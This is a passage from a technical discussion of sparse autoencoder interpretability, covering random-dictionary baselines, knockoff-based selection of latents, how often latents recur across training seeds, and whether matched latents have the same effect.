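A random dictionary like Shen's tests whether the SAE's training improved the match. Suppose the best latent has an AUC of 0.85, while the best under shuffled labels has 0.75. If a random dictionary on the same activations reaches 0.84, the match is not due to chance, but training the SAE barely improved it.

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) found a gap nearly this small when it adapted an earlier method, HalluSAE, to multiple-choice questions. Classifiers based on the latents that HalluSAE selected averaged an AUC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for random-feature controls.

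The random dictionary needs to match the SAE's L0 as well as its number of latents, because the spread of chance scores depends on how often latents are active. Ideally it should match the whole distribution of activation frequencies, since two dictionaries with the same L0 can have very different numbers of rarely active latents. Frequency also matters for causal tests. Editing HalluSAE's latents changed the model's preferences between answers far more than editing random ones, but the two sets weren't matched for how often they were active. The edits also didn't correct detectably more wrong answers.

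### Knockoffs: a fake copy of every latent

Corrections based on one latent at a time can keep a latent that only correlates with a more useful one. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every latent a fake competitor. The fake copies must have two properties:

- Swapping any latents with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all latents and copies unchanged.
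- The copies contain no information about the label beyond what the real latents contain.

Let X be the table of activations after subtracting each latent's mean, with one row per text, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the latents. Enkhbayar's copies are

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + noise

where S is a diagonal matrix that sets how far the copies differ from the originals, and the noise has covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S. The copies then have the same correlations with one another as the originals, and almost the same correlations with the other originals. No step uses the labels.

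Next, a logistic regression predicts the label from the latents and the copies together, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Each latent's score is

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its copy|

A latent that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W above t. The method picks the smallest t for which

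(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and keeps the latents with W of at least t.

Enkhbayar took an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-70M, kept the 512 with the highest average activation, and tested them on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With q = 0.1, the rule selected 129 latents, or 25%. This implies that at most 11 latents scored lower than their copies by the margin required for selection.

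The method guarantees that, averaged over repetitions of the whole procedure, at most 10% of the selected latents are false. This is weaker than Enkhbayar's suggested wording, that at most 10% of these 129 are false. The guarantee also requires copies with the right joint distribution. The formula above produces such copies for normally distributed data, but SAE latents are never negative and usually zero, while their copies can take any value. The abstract acknowledges this "Gaussian surrogate", yet the introduction says the method doesn't assume normality. The reported results don't show how far the actual false discovery rate is from 10%.

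The other 383 latents are not necessarily noise, although Enkhbayar concludes that they are. The method counts a latent as "false" if it adds no information about the label *given the other latents*. If an SAE has two near-duplicate latents for praise, neither adds much to the other, and the method may reject both. Near-duplicates also force S to be small, which makes all the copies resemble their originals and leaves little difference to measure. Keeping only the most active latents removes the rarely active ones, for which chance matches are a particular problem.

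### How many latents recur with a different seed

Knockoffs and corrections apply to one trained SAE, but another SAE trained on the same data may have different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting values.

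The study paired the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. These matches can't be luck, since the best of 32,768 random directions in this 768-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with a given latent.

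About 35% of the latents in each of seven more SAEs appeared in none of the others. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. Larger dictionaries and more active latents lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. ReLU SAEs were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent recurred in the others. They required a decoder cosine of only 0.7 for a match. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable group only to about 8% after 10 billion tokens. On a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no latents were stable, but auto-interpretability scores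 could still be high. Measuring recurrence can therefore reveal a failure that is not visible in those scores.

The amount of training data matters too. In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-2B, using the criteria of Paulo and Belrose:

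| Training tokens | ReLU, same partner in both pairings | ReLU, shared | BatchTopK, same partner in both pairings | BatchTopK, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction and single-latent probing came close to their 500-million-token results with far less data. This fits Liu's finding that directions settle long after reconstruction does.

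The SAEs may agree partly because they started from the same random values. In two of the three example pairs Ghosh and colleagues show, the matching latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting values had been different. Paulo and Belrose raise the same concern about matches between layers in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all started from one seed. Studies of recurrence should use different seeds and state that they did.

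### Whether matched latents do the same thing

A matching direction doesn't guarantee matching behaviour. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents with identical decoder directions may never be active together, and that latents can have exactly proportional activations even if their directions are perpendicular. Both cases are possible even when the two SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly.

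Matches can also be lopsided, which a yes-or-no match would hide. Suvorikova and colleagues compared two latents, one from each of two SAEs trained on a tiny story-writing model, that were most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". They used a method that divides each latent's activity among its counterparts in the other SAE. It assigned almost 99% of the first latent's activity to the second, but this accounted for only 55% of the second's activity.

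In the November 2026 study of image models, where removing a latent and its match had nearly the same effect for 12% to 70% of pairs, Li also gives a formula for how far two removals differ at the edited layer:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine of the two latents' activations across the data, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. The best possible r gives an error of 1 − (cρ)², so a pair can pass only if cρ is at least 0.87. Two latents with a decoder cosine of 0.7 have an error of at least 0.51, even if their activations are perfectly proportional.

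The usual threshold of 0.7 is therefore too low for replacing one latent with another. In the layer with the lowest pass rate, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though their encoder and decoder cosines were both above 0.7. The formula correctly predicted the effect on the network's final output for about 99% of pairs, so it can serve as a quick first check. Li still recommends measuring the output when the final effect matters, because one pair passed at the edited layer but consistently failed at the output.

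An even stricter test requires a latent to pass in every seed. Of the 640 latents tested in each of the three settings, 50, 211 and 368 passed, as did their matches in all four other SAEs.

### Can a latent that does not recur still be real?

A latent found in only one SAE can still reliably track something in the text. One latent that Paulo and Belrose examined was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.865, but its cosine similarity with its closest partner in the other SAE was only about 0.10. Recurring latents had higher scores on average, yet many latents found in only one SAE also scored well. If such a latent matches a label on held-out data, the match holds whether or not another SAE learns a similar latent.

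A true feature can also fail to recur across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, because different SAEs divided the plane in different ways.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens in GPT-2, where unstable latents from different seeds occupy similar regions of the activation space. The evidence is weaker there, because those regions cover about 60% of the available dimensions, whereas a plane has only two. They accept that their model may not explain every unstable latent.

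Non-recurring (unstable) latents seem to matter less. In GPT-2, removing unstable latents damaged reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed to compensate for their lower activity. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. A simple split into several latents also rarely explains why a latent has no good match in the other SAE. When Li tried to reproduce a poorly matched latent's effect with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE, at most 11 pairs passed in any setting, out of at least 544.

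Recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence about the network than about a latent's label. A latent that appears with only one seed is weak evidence that the network represents its concept as a separate unit. But recurrence can't prove this either, since separate runs can produce the same error.

A more direct check for a labelled concept is to repeat the whole search in several SAEs trained from different seeds and compare the held-out scores. If each SAE has a latent that matches the label well, the concept is reproducible even if the decoder directions differ. If only one does, the researcher can still use that latent as a detector, but should not claim that SAEs reliably find the concept in the network.
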